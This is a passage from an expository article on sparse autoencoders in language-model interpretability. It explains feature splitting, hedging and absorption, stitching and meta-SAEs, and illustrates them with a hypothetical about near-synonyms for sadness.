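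Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that an SAE may miss the features a model uses because the loss rewards latents for frequent combinations of features. Till's "true features" are roughly directions that each stand for one thing, affect the model's output and cannot be broken down into simpler ones. Suppose a model has three such features. A and B are common and often occur together, while C is rare. An SAE with three latents could learn one for each feature. It could also learn one for A alone, one for B alone and one for A and B together, so that only one latent is active when both occur. That would leave no latent for C, but the total loss would still be lower if C is rare enough and the sparsity penalty is strong enough.

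Till considers two remedies. A larger dictionary has room for C, but training may use the extra latents for A and B combined in other proportions. A weaker penalty makes training less likely to produce combinations, but it also weakens the pressure that is supposed to separate features. Till also uses the argument to explain why Bricken and colleagues found one latent for "the" in mathematical prose and another for "the" in physics writing. The model might represent only the word and the two subjects, and the combinations might arise only in the SAE.

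The same could happen to "sadness" and "feeling sad". Suppose the model uses the same emotion direction for both, and adds one direction for the noun and another for the verb phrase. If these three directions are perpendicular and the emotion accounts for 80% of each activation's squared length, the cosine between the two expressions is again 0.8. Latents for the three true features would reconstruct both expressions perfectly, but their activations would add up to $0.89+0.45=1.34$ for each expression. With one latent per expression, the total is only 1. With enough slots, the SAE would therefore have separate latents for "sadness" and "feeling sad" even though the model had a single feature for the emotion. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also shows that an L1 penalty favours extra directions even when the dictionary already contains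 a complete set.

One reader of Till's post argued that, with unlimited latents and data, an SAE could give every input its own latent, which would make reconstruction and sparsity perfect but discard all the structure in the data. The reader still preferred too much splitting to too little, since researchers can trace a model's computations even if some features are split into pieces. Till replied that a simple encoder could not keep so many latents from activating on neighbouring inputs unless all inputs had the same strength, and that rare features might still be missing altogether. The reply fits the later synthetic results, in which splitting continued much further when strength was fixed. This limit on the encoder does little to prevent splitting between two words, though, because an encoder can easily separate two directions at any strength.

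Dorrell later worked out the case where the idealised SAE has an unlimited number of latents. If an input activates two latents that point in different directions, a single latent pointing at the input can reconstruct it equally well with less total activation. With enough latents, one optimal solution uses a separate latent for each distinct direction in the data, measured from the SAE's offset, so inputs that differ only in strength can share a latent.

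Splitting a feature can lower the loss even when the data contain no finer features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) reproduced splitting in synthetic data in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the data came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. A dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of penalties.

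Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The person receiving the book can be named first or second, and the SAE spread this two-way distinction over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small group of sentences, and the groups mostly didn't overlap and had no obvious meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents had different roles in the model.

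Till proposed penalising latents for pointing in similar directions. A commenter tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of latents active. The test didn't show that the resulting latents are closer to the model's features. Till also noted that too strong a penalty would hide true features that point in similar directions. Separate features for two near-synonyms would probably be among them.

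It can be hard to decide which features are the true ones. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument on data whose features they had chosen. Each input combined one of two $x$ features with one of two $y$ features, as an object has both a colour and a shape. Almost all the latents they obtained represented pairs. Commenters objected that the SAE could not identify the features the researchers had in mind, since every input was a pair and the data varied most along the directions of the pairs. Anders agreed that the pairs were the real features in the first dataset, where the two features in a pair always had equal strength. Till added that the more worrying outcome, a feature with no latent at all, would probably require some features to be much rarer than others.

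The objection also applies to emotion words. If a model's sadness direction occurred only in the activations of "sadness" and "feeling sad", the data would contain no evidence that the direction is a unit. This is another reason to test control sentences that convey sadness without using either expression.

### Feature hedging

When a dictionary is too small to give two near-synonyms separate latents, the latent they share usually represents more than their common meaning. In the example with three perpendicular directions and equal frequencies, the shared latent has a cosine of 0.94 with the emotion direction and 0.24 with each of the two grammatical directions. If "sadness" accounts for 90% of the uses and "feeling sad" for 10%, the cosines are 0.91 with the emotion, 0.42 with the noun and 0.04 with the verb phrase, so the latent partly represents nouns as well as sadness.

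Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this kind of mixing feature hedging. They trained an SAE with a single latent on synthetic data with two perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the latent correctly matched one of them. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, in a fifth of the first's occurrences, the latent included the second at about a quarter of the strength of the first. When the features occurred together less often than chance would predict, the latent included a negative amount of the second.

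One latent mixes two features because representing both imperfectly gives a lower reconstruction error than representing one perfectly and ignoring the other. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing in one case, where the features were positively correlated but could each occur alone. A second latent removed it for correlated features and for features that tended not to occur together. But if one feature always implies the other, extra latents can lead to absorption instead.

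Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. In a separate test, they added one latent, which came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links.

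An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 features, about 11 of them present at a time, and trained an SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 5. Its mixed latents had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features with the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Training would therefore move the SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it started there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

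A split between "sadness" and "feeling sad" can therefore come from the training objective even if the language model treats them almost alike. For two equally common expressions, a split lowers the loss by their combined frequency times $(1-c)/2$. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 will split before a pair with a cosine of 0.8 if it is more than twenty times as frequent, even though the model distinguishes its two expressions far less.

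A merge can also hide a real difference. In the first example, the shared latent is active at 0.95 on both expressions, and they differ only in the tenth of each activation's squared length that this latent leaves out. Shi and colleagues point out that a merged latent is a mistake only if the model represents the features separately, which the SAE's latents alone cannot show.

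## First-letter detectors that miss some words

To find out whether an SAE latent misses part of a concept, researchers need to know which words the concept covers and whether the model represents it on those words. Both are open to dispute for sadness. They are easier to establish for spelling, because "short" clearly starts with S and a simple prompt shows whether the model can identify that letter. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) therefore tested whether latents that seem to stand for a first letter are active on all the words they should cover. The paper introduced the term "feature absorption".

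Most of the tests used Google's Gemma 2 2B model and Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind published for that model. Chanin and colleagues tested more than 200 of these SAEs, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. They also trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each prompt gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word without its answer. The researchers recorded the model's activation at the new word's token.

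The researchers compared the latents with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that each learn one direction in the activations. They trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the other 20%. If a probe correctly classifies S words it was not trained on, the activations of S words must share something that a single direction can detect. For each letter, the researchers then chose the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's direction. There was usually one obvious candidate, or at most a few.

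A latent can fail as a first-letter detector by activating on tokens that don't start with the letter or by missing tokens that do. Precision, the share of the tokens activating the latent that start with the letter, measures the first failure. Recall, the share of tokens starting with the letter that activate the latent, measures the second. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a latent with perfect precision and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.67.

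No SAE matched the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the first-letter latents had high precision and low recall, so they were seldom active on words that began with another letter but missed many that began with theirs. The reverse was true in SAEs with a high L0. Average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and about 50 to 100 in the second half. Results differed greatly between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

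### The case of "short"

One SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59 had a latent that looked like a good detector of S words, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a latent for "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word was active.

The "short" latent also carried the first letter. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the general S latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

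Chanin and colleagues then removed each latent in turn (ablation) and measured how much this reduced the gap between the model's score for the right letter and its average score for the wrong ones. Removing the "short" latent reduced the gap by more than 6, while removing any other latent reduced it by less than 0.5. When they first erased the part of the latent's direction that lay along the S probe, removing the rest had no significant effect. The latent's effect on spelling therefore came from its small S component, even though anyone looking at the texts that activate it would have labelled it simply "short".

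### Measuring absorption

Low recall can also come from ordinary feature splitting. In another Gemma Scope SAE, one latent was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Each missed many L words, but together they covered the letter, and the split between them was easy to understand. Chanin and colleagues identified such splits by training a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a further latent as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. A typical split raised F1 by about 0.08, and the latents after that added less than 0.01 each.

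The study looked for absorption in tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents was active. It counted a token as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest ablation effect had a cosine similarity of more than 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

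Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0, and it varied widely between letters. Even latents with high recall had some absorbed words. A high L0 reduces absorption but lowers precision, so the tests revealed no setting that solves the problem. Feature hedging, which they described in a later paper, gets worse as dictionaries get smaller, so changing the size in either direction makes one of the two problems worse. Dictionary size may not have a steady effect on a letter's main latent, either. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the F1 of the best detector for some letters first fell and then rose as the dictionary grew.

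The absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words on which several latents share the letter's direction and words on which the main latent is still weakly active. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, the model moves information about the letter to the position where it answers, so ablating anything at the original word then has little effect. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapted the measure to work at every layer and to count partial and shared absorption. It compared seven types of SAE, and one with nested dictionaries had the least absorption.

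### Why training leaves gaps

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. One feature, the parent, was present in 25% of inputs, and each of the other three in 5%. When all four occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one of the rarer features, the child, occurred only with the parent, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the parent latent stopped activating whenever the child was present, and the child latent output the directions of both features.

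Their proof shows why. Let $f_1$ be the parent's direction and $f_2$ the child's, both of length 1, and let $\delta$ measure the absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The parent latent reads $f_1-\delta f_2$ and writes $f_1$. The child latent reads $f_2$ and writes $f_2+\delta f_1$. If only the parent is present, the activations are 1 and 0. If both are present, they are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

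$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, so reconstruction error doesn't penalize absorption. But the average sum of activations is $p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$, where $p_{11}$ is the share of inputs with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with the parent alone. This sum falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, and with the toy model's frequencies it drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption. The proof lets the child latent's direction grow longer. If its length must stay at 1, as in many SAEs, the child latent's activation rises to 1.41 under complete absorption, which is still less than the combined activation of 2 that separate latents would need. Absorption also appeared without an L1 penalty, in a TopK-family SAE.

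Real features vary in strength and seldom imply each other perfectly. In two more toy models, these properties led to partial absorption, in which the parent latent still activates but more weakly than it should.

| Toy model | Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent varies in strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Parent varies in strength | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
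| Parent varies in strength | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child occurs alone 5% of the time | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Child occurs alone 5% of the time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Child occurs alone 5% of the time | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

An absorbing latent writes the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio. If an input contains more of the parent feature than that ratio provides, the parent latent activates weakly and supplies the rest; otherwise it stays inactive. In the model where the child sometimes occurs alone, a stronger sparsity penalty kept the parent latent inactive whenever both features were present.

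In an online discussion of *A is for Absorption*, a reader asked how an S latent could fail to fire on a word like "snake" if the word's activation contains the S direction. Joseph Bloom, one of the paper's authors, suggested that the encoder can learn a direction for "starts with S but isn't snake" while the decoder still writes the plain "starts with S" direction. The parent latent in the proof does this. Absorption therefore depends on the encoder and decoder having different weights. Forcing them to share weights removed it in the toy models, even with ten features packed into nine dimensions, although the reconstruction in that case was no longer perfect. The toy results don't show whether this would work as well in the SAE of a real language model.

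Another reader doubted that absorption is a fault, since "starts with E, except elephant" would be an accurate label for such a latent. The reply was that anyone tracing how the model spells would have to include the general latent and many latents for single words, when one latent per letter should have been enough. Bloom also stressed that absorption is a measurement error in SAEs and provides little evidence about how language models work.

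### A sadness latent that is silent on "grief"

The same thing could happen with meaning, though for emotion words this is only a hypothesis. Suppose a model represents "grief" as the sum of a sadness direction and a bereavement direction, and an SAE has a latent for sadness in general and another for "grief", which is common enough to have its own. Training would then tend to silence the sadness latent on "grief" and add the sadness direction to the "grief" latent. Someone comparing the active latents would find that "grief" shares no emotion latent with other sad words, and might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent grief as a kind of sadness, even though it uses the same sadness direction for all of them.

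"Sadness" and "feeling sad" could activate different latents in the same way. If "sadness" is a single token, it is a good candidate for its own latent, while "feeling sad" might still activate the general one. Latents for grammatical categories may also miss some words. A reply in the discussion of *A is for Absorption* predicted that a latent for nouns would not activate on some nouns, such as "dogs" and "cats", but added that this would need an experiment.

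A probe could reveal the hidden overlap. One would train it to separate sad sentences from sentences about other emotions, leave out every sentence containing "grief", and then test it on those. Leaving them out is essential, because a probe that had been told that "grief" is sad could simply learn the word. If the probe classifies the new sentences as sad, the next step is to find out which latent carries the direction it uses. Chanin and colleagues suggest a formula that does this without ablation. With $p$ for the probe's direction and $a(x)$ for the model's activation, latent $j$ contributes the share

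$$\frac{h_j(x)\,\langle d_j,p\rangle}{\langle a(x),p\rangle}$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the latent's activation and $d_j$ its decoder direction. Under absorption, the "grief" latent would have a large share and the sadness latent a share of zero.

An ablation would show whether the model uses the part of the "grief" latent that lies along the sadness probe's direction. A prompt could pair a few words with the broader emotion each belongs to, such as "rage" with "anger", and end with "grief". Researchers would remove the "grief" latent and measure how far the score for "sadness" falls compared with the scores for other emotions. They would then repeat the test after erasing the probe's direction from the latent. If the effect disappears, as it did for "short", then "grief" and "sadness" share a concept even though they share no active latent.

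If a sadness probe failed on "grief", the result would be harder to interpret, because the probe might have learned something narrower than sadness, such as crying or loneliness. The researchers could check every answer in the first-letter task.

### From letters to near-synonyms

Absorption could also affect "sadness" and "feeling sad". Neither is a special case of the other, but both may be special cases of the emotion. If the model has a feature for the emotion, each expression implies it, and each expression's latent can absorb it. When both do, the result is the dictionary with one latent per expression that the training loss preferred in the earlier two-word example. The implication is weaker than in spelling, since "short" always starts with S but "sadness" can also be the title of a song. Going by the toy models, partial absorption is then more likely than the emotion's latent not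 firing at all, unless the sparsity penalty is strong.

An absorbing latent also doesn't have to represent a subset of the concept it absorbs. Bloom mentioned one that responded to "assistance" and, more weakly, to "help", and had absorbed both first-letter features. This single example is relevant to near-synonyms because two words with similar meanings shared a latent, while the A latent missed "assistance" and the H latent missed "help". *Looking for feature absorption automatically* describes the general case with deception and Monday, either of which can occur without the other. As in Till's example, an SAE could learn one latent for deception alone, one for Monday alone, and a third for deception on a Monday.

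There is some evidence of absorption outside spelling. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs trained on visual data. An image of a tennis racket, for example, should activate the latents for both "tennis" and "tennis racket". They found both complete absorption and a gradual form, in which the general latent weakens as the specific one strengthens.

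For word meanings, the closest test comes from Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, who studied families of nouns from WordNet, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", in SAEs for Pythia-160M. They use "absorption" for almost the reverse, a single latent for the family that replaces the latents for its members. In their model of training, $k$ members of a family are active at once, each adds a part of its own with squared length $\alpha^2$, and every active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and a single family latent costs $\lambda+\alpha^2k$, so the family latent is cheaper only if

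$$\lambda\ge\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

With $k=1$, this can never happen. In this model, a token that is just one word therefore doesn't lead training to favor a family latent over a latent for the word itself, as long as the dictionary has room for both.

Zhang and colleagues also added directions to Pythia's activations. A family's shared direction raised the model's score for the category's name, and the direction for a single member raised it by the same median amount. This would be expected if the direction for "apple" contains the direction for "fruit". The direction for "grief" might contain the direction for "sadness" in the same way. The experiment did not test whether a general fruit latent fails to activate on "apple".

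The general latent's failure to activate is important because similarity between directions means less for emotion words than for spelling. The meaning of "short" has nothing to do with the letter S, so an S component in its latent needs an explanation. A latent for "grief" would probably point partly towards sadness under any theory, even one in which the general sadness latent is also active on "grief".

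*Looking for feature absorption automatically* tried to find absorption without probes by searching Gemma Scope for pairs of latents that have similar effects on a later layer but are never active on the same token. The scores did not reliably identify pairs that looked like absorption. Some pairs seemed unrelated, and others activated together once the researchers wrote a suitable prompt. Pairs of single-token latents also caused false positives. For example, latents for "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects and never be active together, even though neither had absorbed anything. Separate latents for two near-synonyms would show the same pattern.

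## What happens to a concept as the dictionary grows

If training rewards splitting wherever a dictionary has room, near-synonyms that share a latent in a small SAE should have separate latents in a larger one. Researchers observed this kind of splitting before they had a theory of it. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared SAEs of several sizes for a one-layer model and named the effect "feature splitting". Their main example was base64, which encodes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

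The SAE with 512 latents had one for base64 strings, which seemed to be active on all their tokens. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three that together covered about the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. These two predicted similar continuations, except that the digit latent favoured further digits less. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token with a single digit is never followed by another digit. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. One clue was "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces.

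The split between letters and digits is therefore partly due to how the tokenizer divides text, and "sadness" and "feeling sad" could have separate latents for an equally shallow reason. Those latents would then reflect a real difference in the model's predictions, but only in which words can come next.

Other splits followed the subject of the text. The smallest SAE had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The SAE with 16,384 latents had separate versions for machine learning, algebra and physics. The first made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, the second "quotient" and "subgroup", and the third "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. A larger dictionary can therefore separate uses of a single word as well as synonyms,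 and it might separate the "sad" in "feeling sad" from the "sad" in "a sad excuse" before it separates it from "sadness".

Bricken and colleagues traced latents from one SAE size to the next by comparing their activations. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity twice, once on the tokens where the first latent was active and once on the tokens where the second was, and kept the higher value. This avoids the usual penalty for narrow latents, so the earlier example of a latent and one of its halves scores 1 instead of 0.71. They linked latents that scored above about 0.4. The links did not form a tree, because a latent in a larger SAE could combine parts of several latents in a smaller one.

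A small dictionary can also make the model look cruder than it is. Some latents in the small SAEs were active on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. This puzzled the researchers, who saw no reason for the layer they studied to use capacity on something so simple. Larger SAEs had many "P" latents, which were active in different contexts and had different effects on the model's predictions. A latent that is active on every "sad" could similarly combine several more specific features.

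### Neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. About 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. This left the largest SAE with about 12 million working latents.

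"Scaling Monosemanticity" also examined the neighbourhoods of chosen latents, meaning the latents with the most similar decoder directions. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, also in San Francisco, were close to one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist regions in other countries were further still. In this neighbourhood, the larger SAEs both divided an existing concept and added a new one. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents, while none of the nearest latents in the smallest SAE seemed related to earthquakes.

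In the neighbourhood of a latent for inner conflict, latents for balancing trade-offs lay near ones for opposing principles and legal conflict, while latents for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt were in a different part. Similar directions there indicate related topics, and guilt and reluctance are related without being near-synonyms. A high cosine similarity between two latents for sad expressions would therefore not show whether they represent near-synonyms or only related concepts.

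The SAE with a million latents also had a latent that the researchers labelled "Sadness". The passages that activated it most include people "drenched in sorrow", a crying boy, a sad child and a widow in mourning. Templeton and colleagues tested it on a sentence in which John wants to be alone and the model completes "John feels". It was one of the two latents that contributed most to "sad" rather than "happy", although no word for sadness appeared earlier in the text. At this size, Claude's sadness vocabulary seems to share at least one latent that follows the emotion more than the wording. The same dictionary could still contain narrower latents for particular sad words.

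### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues also asked which concepts have a latent of their own. They gave the model a short description, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Claude explain what each responds to. A person then judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. Chemical elements that are common in the training text almost always had a latent, and rare ones did not.

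The same held for cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 single-word names in each category. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold of roughly one divided by the number of working latents, or slightly less. A dictionary would need on the order of a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

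Suppose that "sadness" occurs three times in a million tokens and "feeling sad" once in two million. The smallest SAE, with about a million working latents, would probably have a separate latent for "sadness" but not for "feeling sad". The middle SAE, with about 2.7 million, would probably have one for each. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the rule comes from names of distinct things, and giving two similar concepts separate latents improves the loss much less than covering something new. A near-synonym probably has to be much more common than a metal to get its own latent.

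A model can know about something that has no latent of its own. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but only about 60% of them had a latent in the largest SAE. Several general latents can also combine to represent a specific thing. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City. Similarly, a latent for sadness and one for reports of an inner state could together represent "feeling sad" without a latent for the phrase.

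### Stitching dictionaries together

The San Francisco and earthquake examples were hand-picked. To measure how much of a larger dictionary is new, Leask and colleagues (ICLR 2025) invented a method called stitching. They wanted to know whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further, and they used stitching to test completeness.

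They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, each twice the size of the one before, from 768 latents to 98,304. They also used two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. An SAE's output is a sum of separate contributions, so a researcher can take a latent from a larger SAE and add its contribution to the output of a smaller one:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_{\text{small}} + h_j(x)\,d_j$$

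As before, $h_j(x)$ is the latent's activation and $d_j$ is its decoder direction. (The full method also averages the two decoder offsets, which were almost identical.) If the squared error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's latents by their highest decoder cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. They called a latent novel if this similarity was 0.7 or less, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. For the Gemma SAEs, they set the threshold at 0.4 because added latents began to make the smaller SAE worse at a lower similarity.

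Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier report on the same experiments, give the counts for moving from 768 to 1,536 latents:

| Latents in the SAE with 1,536 | Number | Adding it lowers the error | Adding it raises the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (cosine of 0.7 or less) | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) | 879 | 281 | 598 |

The "make sure" latent was one of the 657 novel latents, which together reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10% when added to it. The most similar latents in the smaller SAE responded to "suggest" and "note", to "surely" and "no doubt", and to words for protection and privacy, with cosine similarities of only 0.30 to 0.35. None of these is a synonym of "make sure", though each shares part of its meaning or use.

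When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some latent in the other SAE. About 6% would therefore count as novel, compared with 43% after doubling the dictionary from 768, so most of the novelty in that step comes from the added size. The 94% is much higher than some of the figures for agreement between seeds given earlier, partly because their comparison let several latents match the same one.

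A reconstruction latent can replace its counterparts in the small SAE, but it can't simply be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents above the threshold, then replaced the small SAE's latents in each connected group with the large SAE's. Most swaps raised the error a little, but nearly all reduced the number of active latents. They could move gradually from one dictionary size to the next by adding the novel latents first and then swapping the rest.

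The two-word example shows how the method would treat a split between near-synonyms. The shared latent leaves a squared error of 0.1 on "sadness". Adding the larger SAE's "sadness" latent alongside it makes the output overshoot and raises the error to 0.9. Replacing the shared latent with both specific ones reduces the error to zero. The "sadness" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the shared one, so the method would count it as a reconstruction latent.

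A latent in the larger SAE can count as a redescription even if it separates two expressions that the smaller SAE could not distinguish. If the smaller SAE had one latent halfway between the activations for two equally common expressions, that latent would have a cosine of 0.707 with each, even if the two activations were perpendicular. This is just over the threshold of 0.7, so if the larger SAE had a separate latent for each expression, both would count as redescriptions. The 281 reconstruction latents that lowered the error when added may include some like these. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary.

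They also built "Frankenstein SAEs" by going through the dictionaries in order of size and adding only latents whose cosine similarity to every latent already included was below 0.7. After they retrained the decoder, one with about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Frankenstein SAEs use many more latents per token. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size. This method would let a latent for sad language in general exclude later, narrower latents for "sadness" or "feeling sad" that point in nearly the same direction.

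### Taking a latent apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as one would expect if the larger SAE had combined them, as in the earlier example of colours and shapes. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and equally strong, the combined latent has the direction

$$d_{\text{blue square}} = 0.71\,d_{\text{blue}} + 0.71\,d_{\text{square}}$$

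and the other eight combinations have the same form. Someone who had only the nine combined directions could recover the six simpler ones by looking for a small set of parts from which to build them all.

An SAE does this kind of search, so Leask and colleagues trained one on the decoder directions of another. They call the new SAE a meta-SAE and its components meta-latents. They trained it to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE from 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each direction.

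The meta-SAE decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E. It decomposed a latent for rugby into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words beginning with R. Both lists mix meaning with spelling. If a latent for "sadness" decomposed in the same way, it might have one meta-latent for the emotion and others for abstract nouns or the letter S. The emotion meta-latent might also be part of the latent for "feeling sad", and the meta-SAE could then reveal a common part that the list of active latents does not show.

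To check the meta-latents, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They also found that the meta-latents pointed in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When they replaced the meta-latents' directions with those of the ordinary latents and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE lost little accuracy.

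The results show that many latents of a large SAE can be approximately described using those of a small one, but they are weaker evidence about GPT-2 itself. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and the remaining 45% may include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German physicists. There were also about 21 latents for every meta-latent, so the meta-SAE would have had to represent them through shared parts even if every latent were a basic unit of the model. Testing whether GPT-2 assembles "Einstein" from these parts would require interventions on the model.

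### The dispute over canonical units

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised list of "true features". Many of these would lie in tight clusters, because features that lead to similar predictions should have similar directions. A small dictionary would summarise the model with one latent for each cluster. On this view, if "sadness" and "feeling sad" are separate true features, they share a latent in small SAEs and have two nearly parallel latents in large ones, which further growth leaves unchanged.

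*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, published in October 2026, defends a different version of the idea that there is a true list of features. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features, which it calls atoms, from a fixed list. It proves that if the atoms occur in every combination and their strengths vary enough, no other suitable dictionary can rebuild the activations exactly with fewer latents active at a time. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would need at least twice as many active on some inputs.

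In the blue square example, a single latent can reconstruct every blue square if all of them are equally blue and equally square. But if the two strengths vary independently, the activations fill a two-dimensional region, and each latent alone covers only a line through it. No finite number of lines fills the region, so exact reconstruction requires two active latents. The same could be true of "sadness" if the model represents the emotion more strongly for "overwhelming sadness" than for "a touch of sadness" but represents the noun direction equally strongly for both. No single latent would then fit both phrases exactly.

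According to the theory, a dictionary smaller than the full list should still recover the most common atoms, provided that it allows the right number of active latents. Atom $i$ appears once

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $p_i$ is how often the atom occurs, $C$ is a constant, and $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common, with $m$ the dictionary size. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep most of what smaller ones found. The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, at the usual cosine of 0.7, in every one of the five larger sizes. They also trained SAEs on different collections of text, and any two of these shared between 26% and 59% of their directions.

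To explain the latents that do split, the theory describes a family of three atoms, for pets, dogs and cats. With one latent, the SAE learns mostly "pet" with a little of each animal. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent covers pets in general. With three, it can learn each atom separately, so the general pet latent returns.

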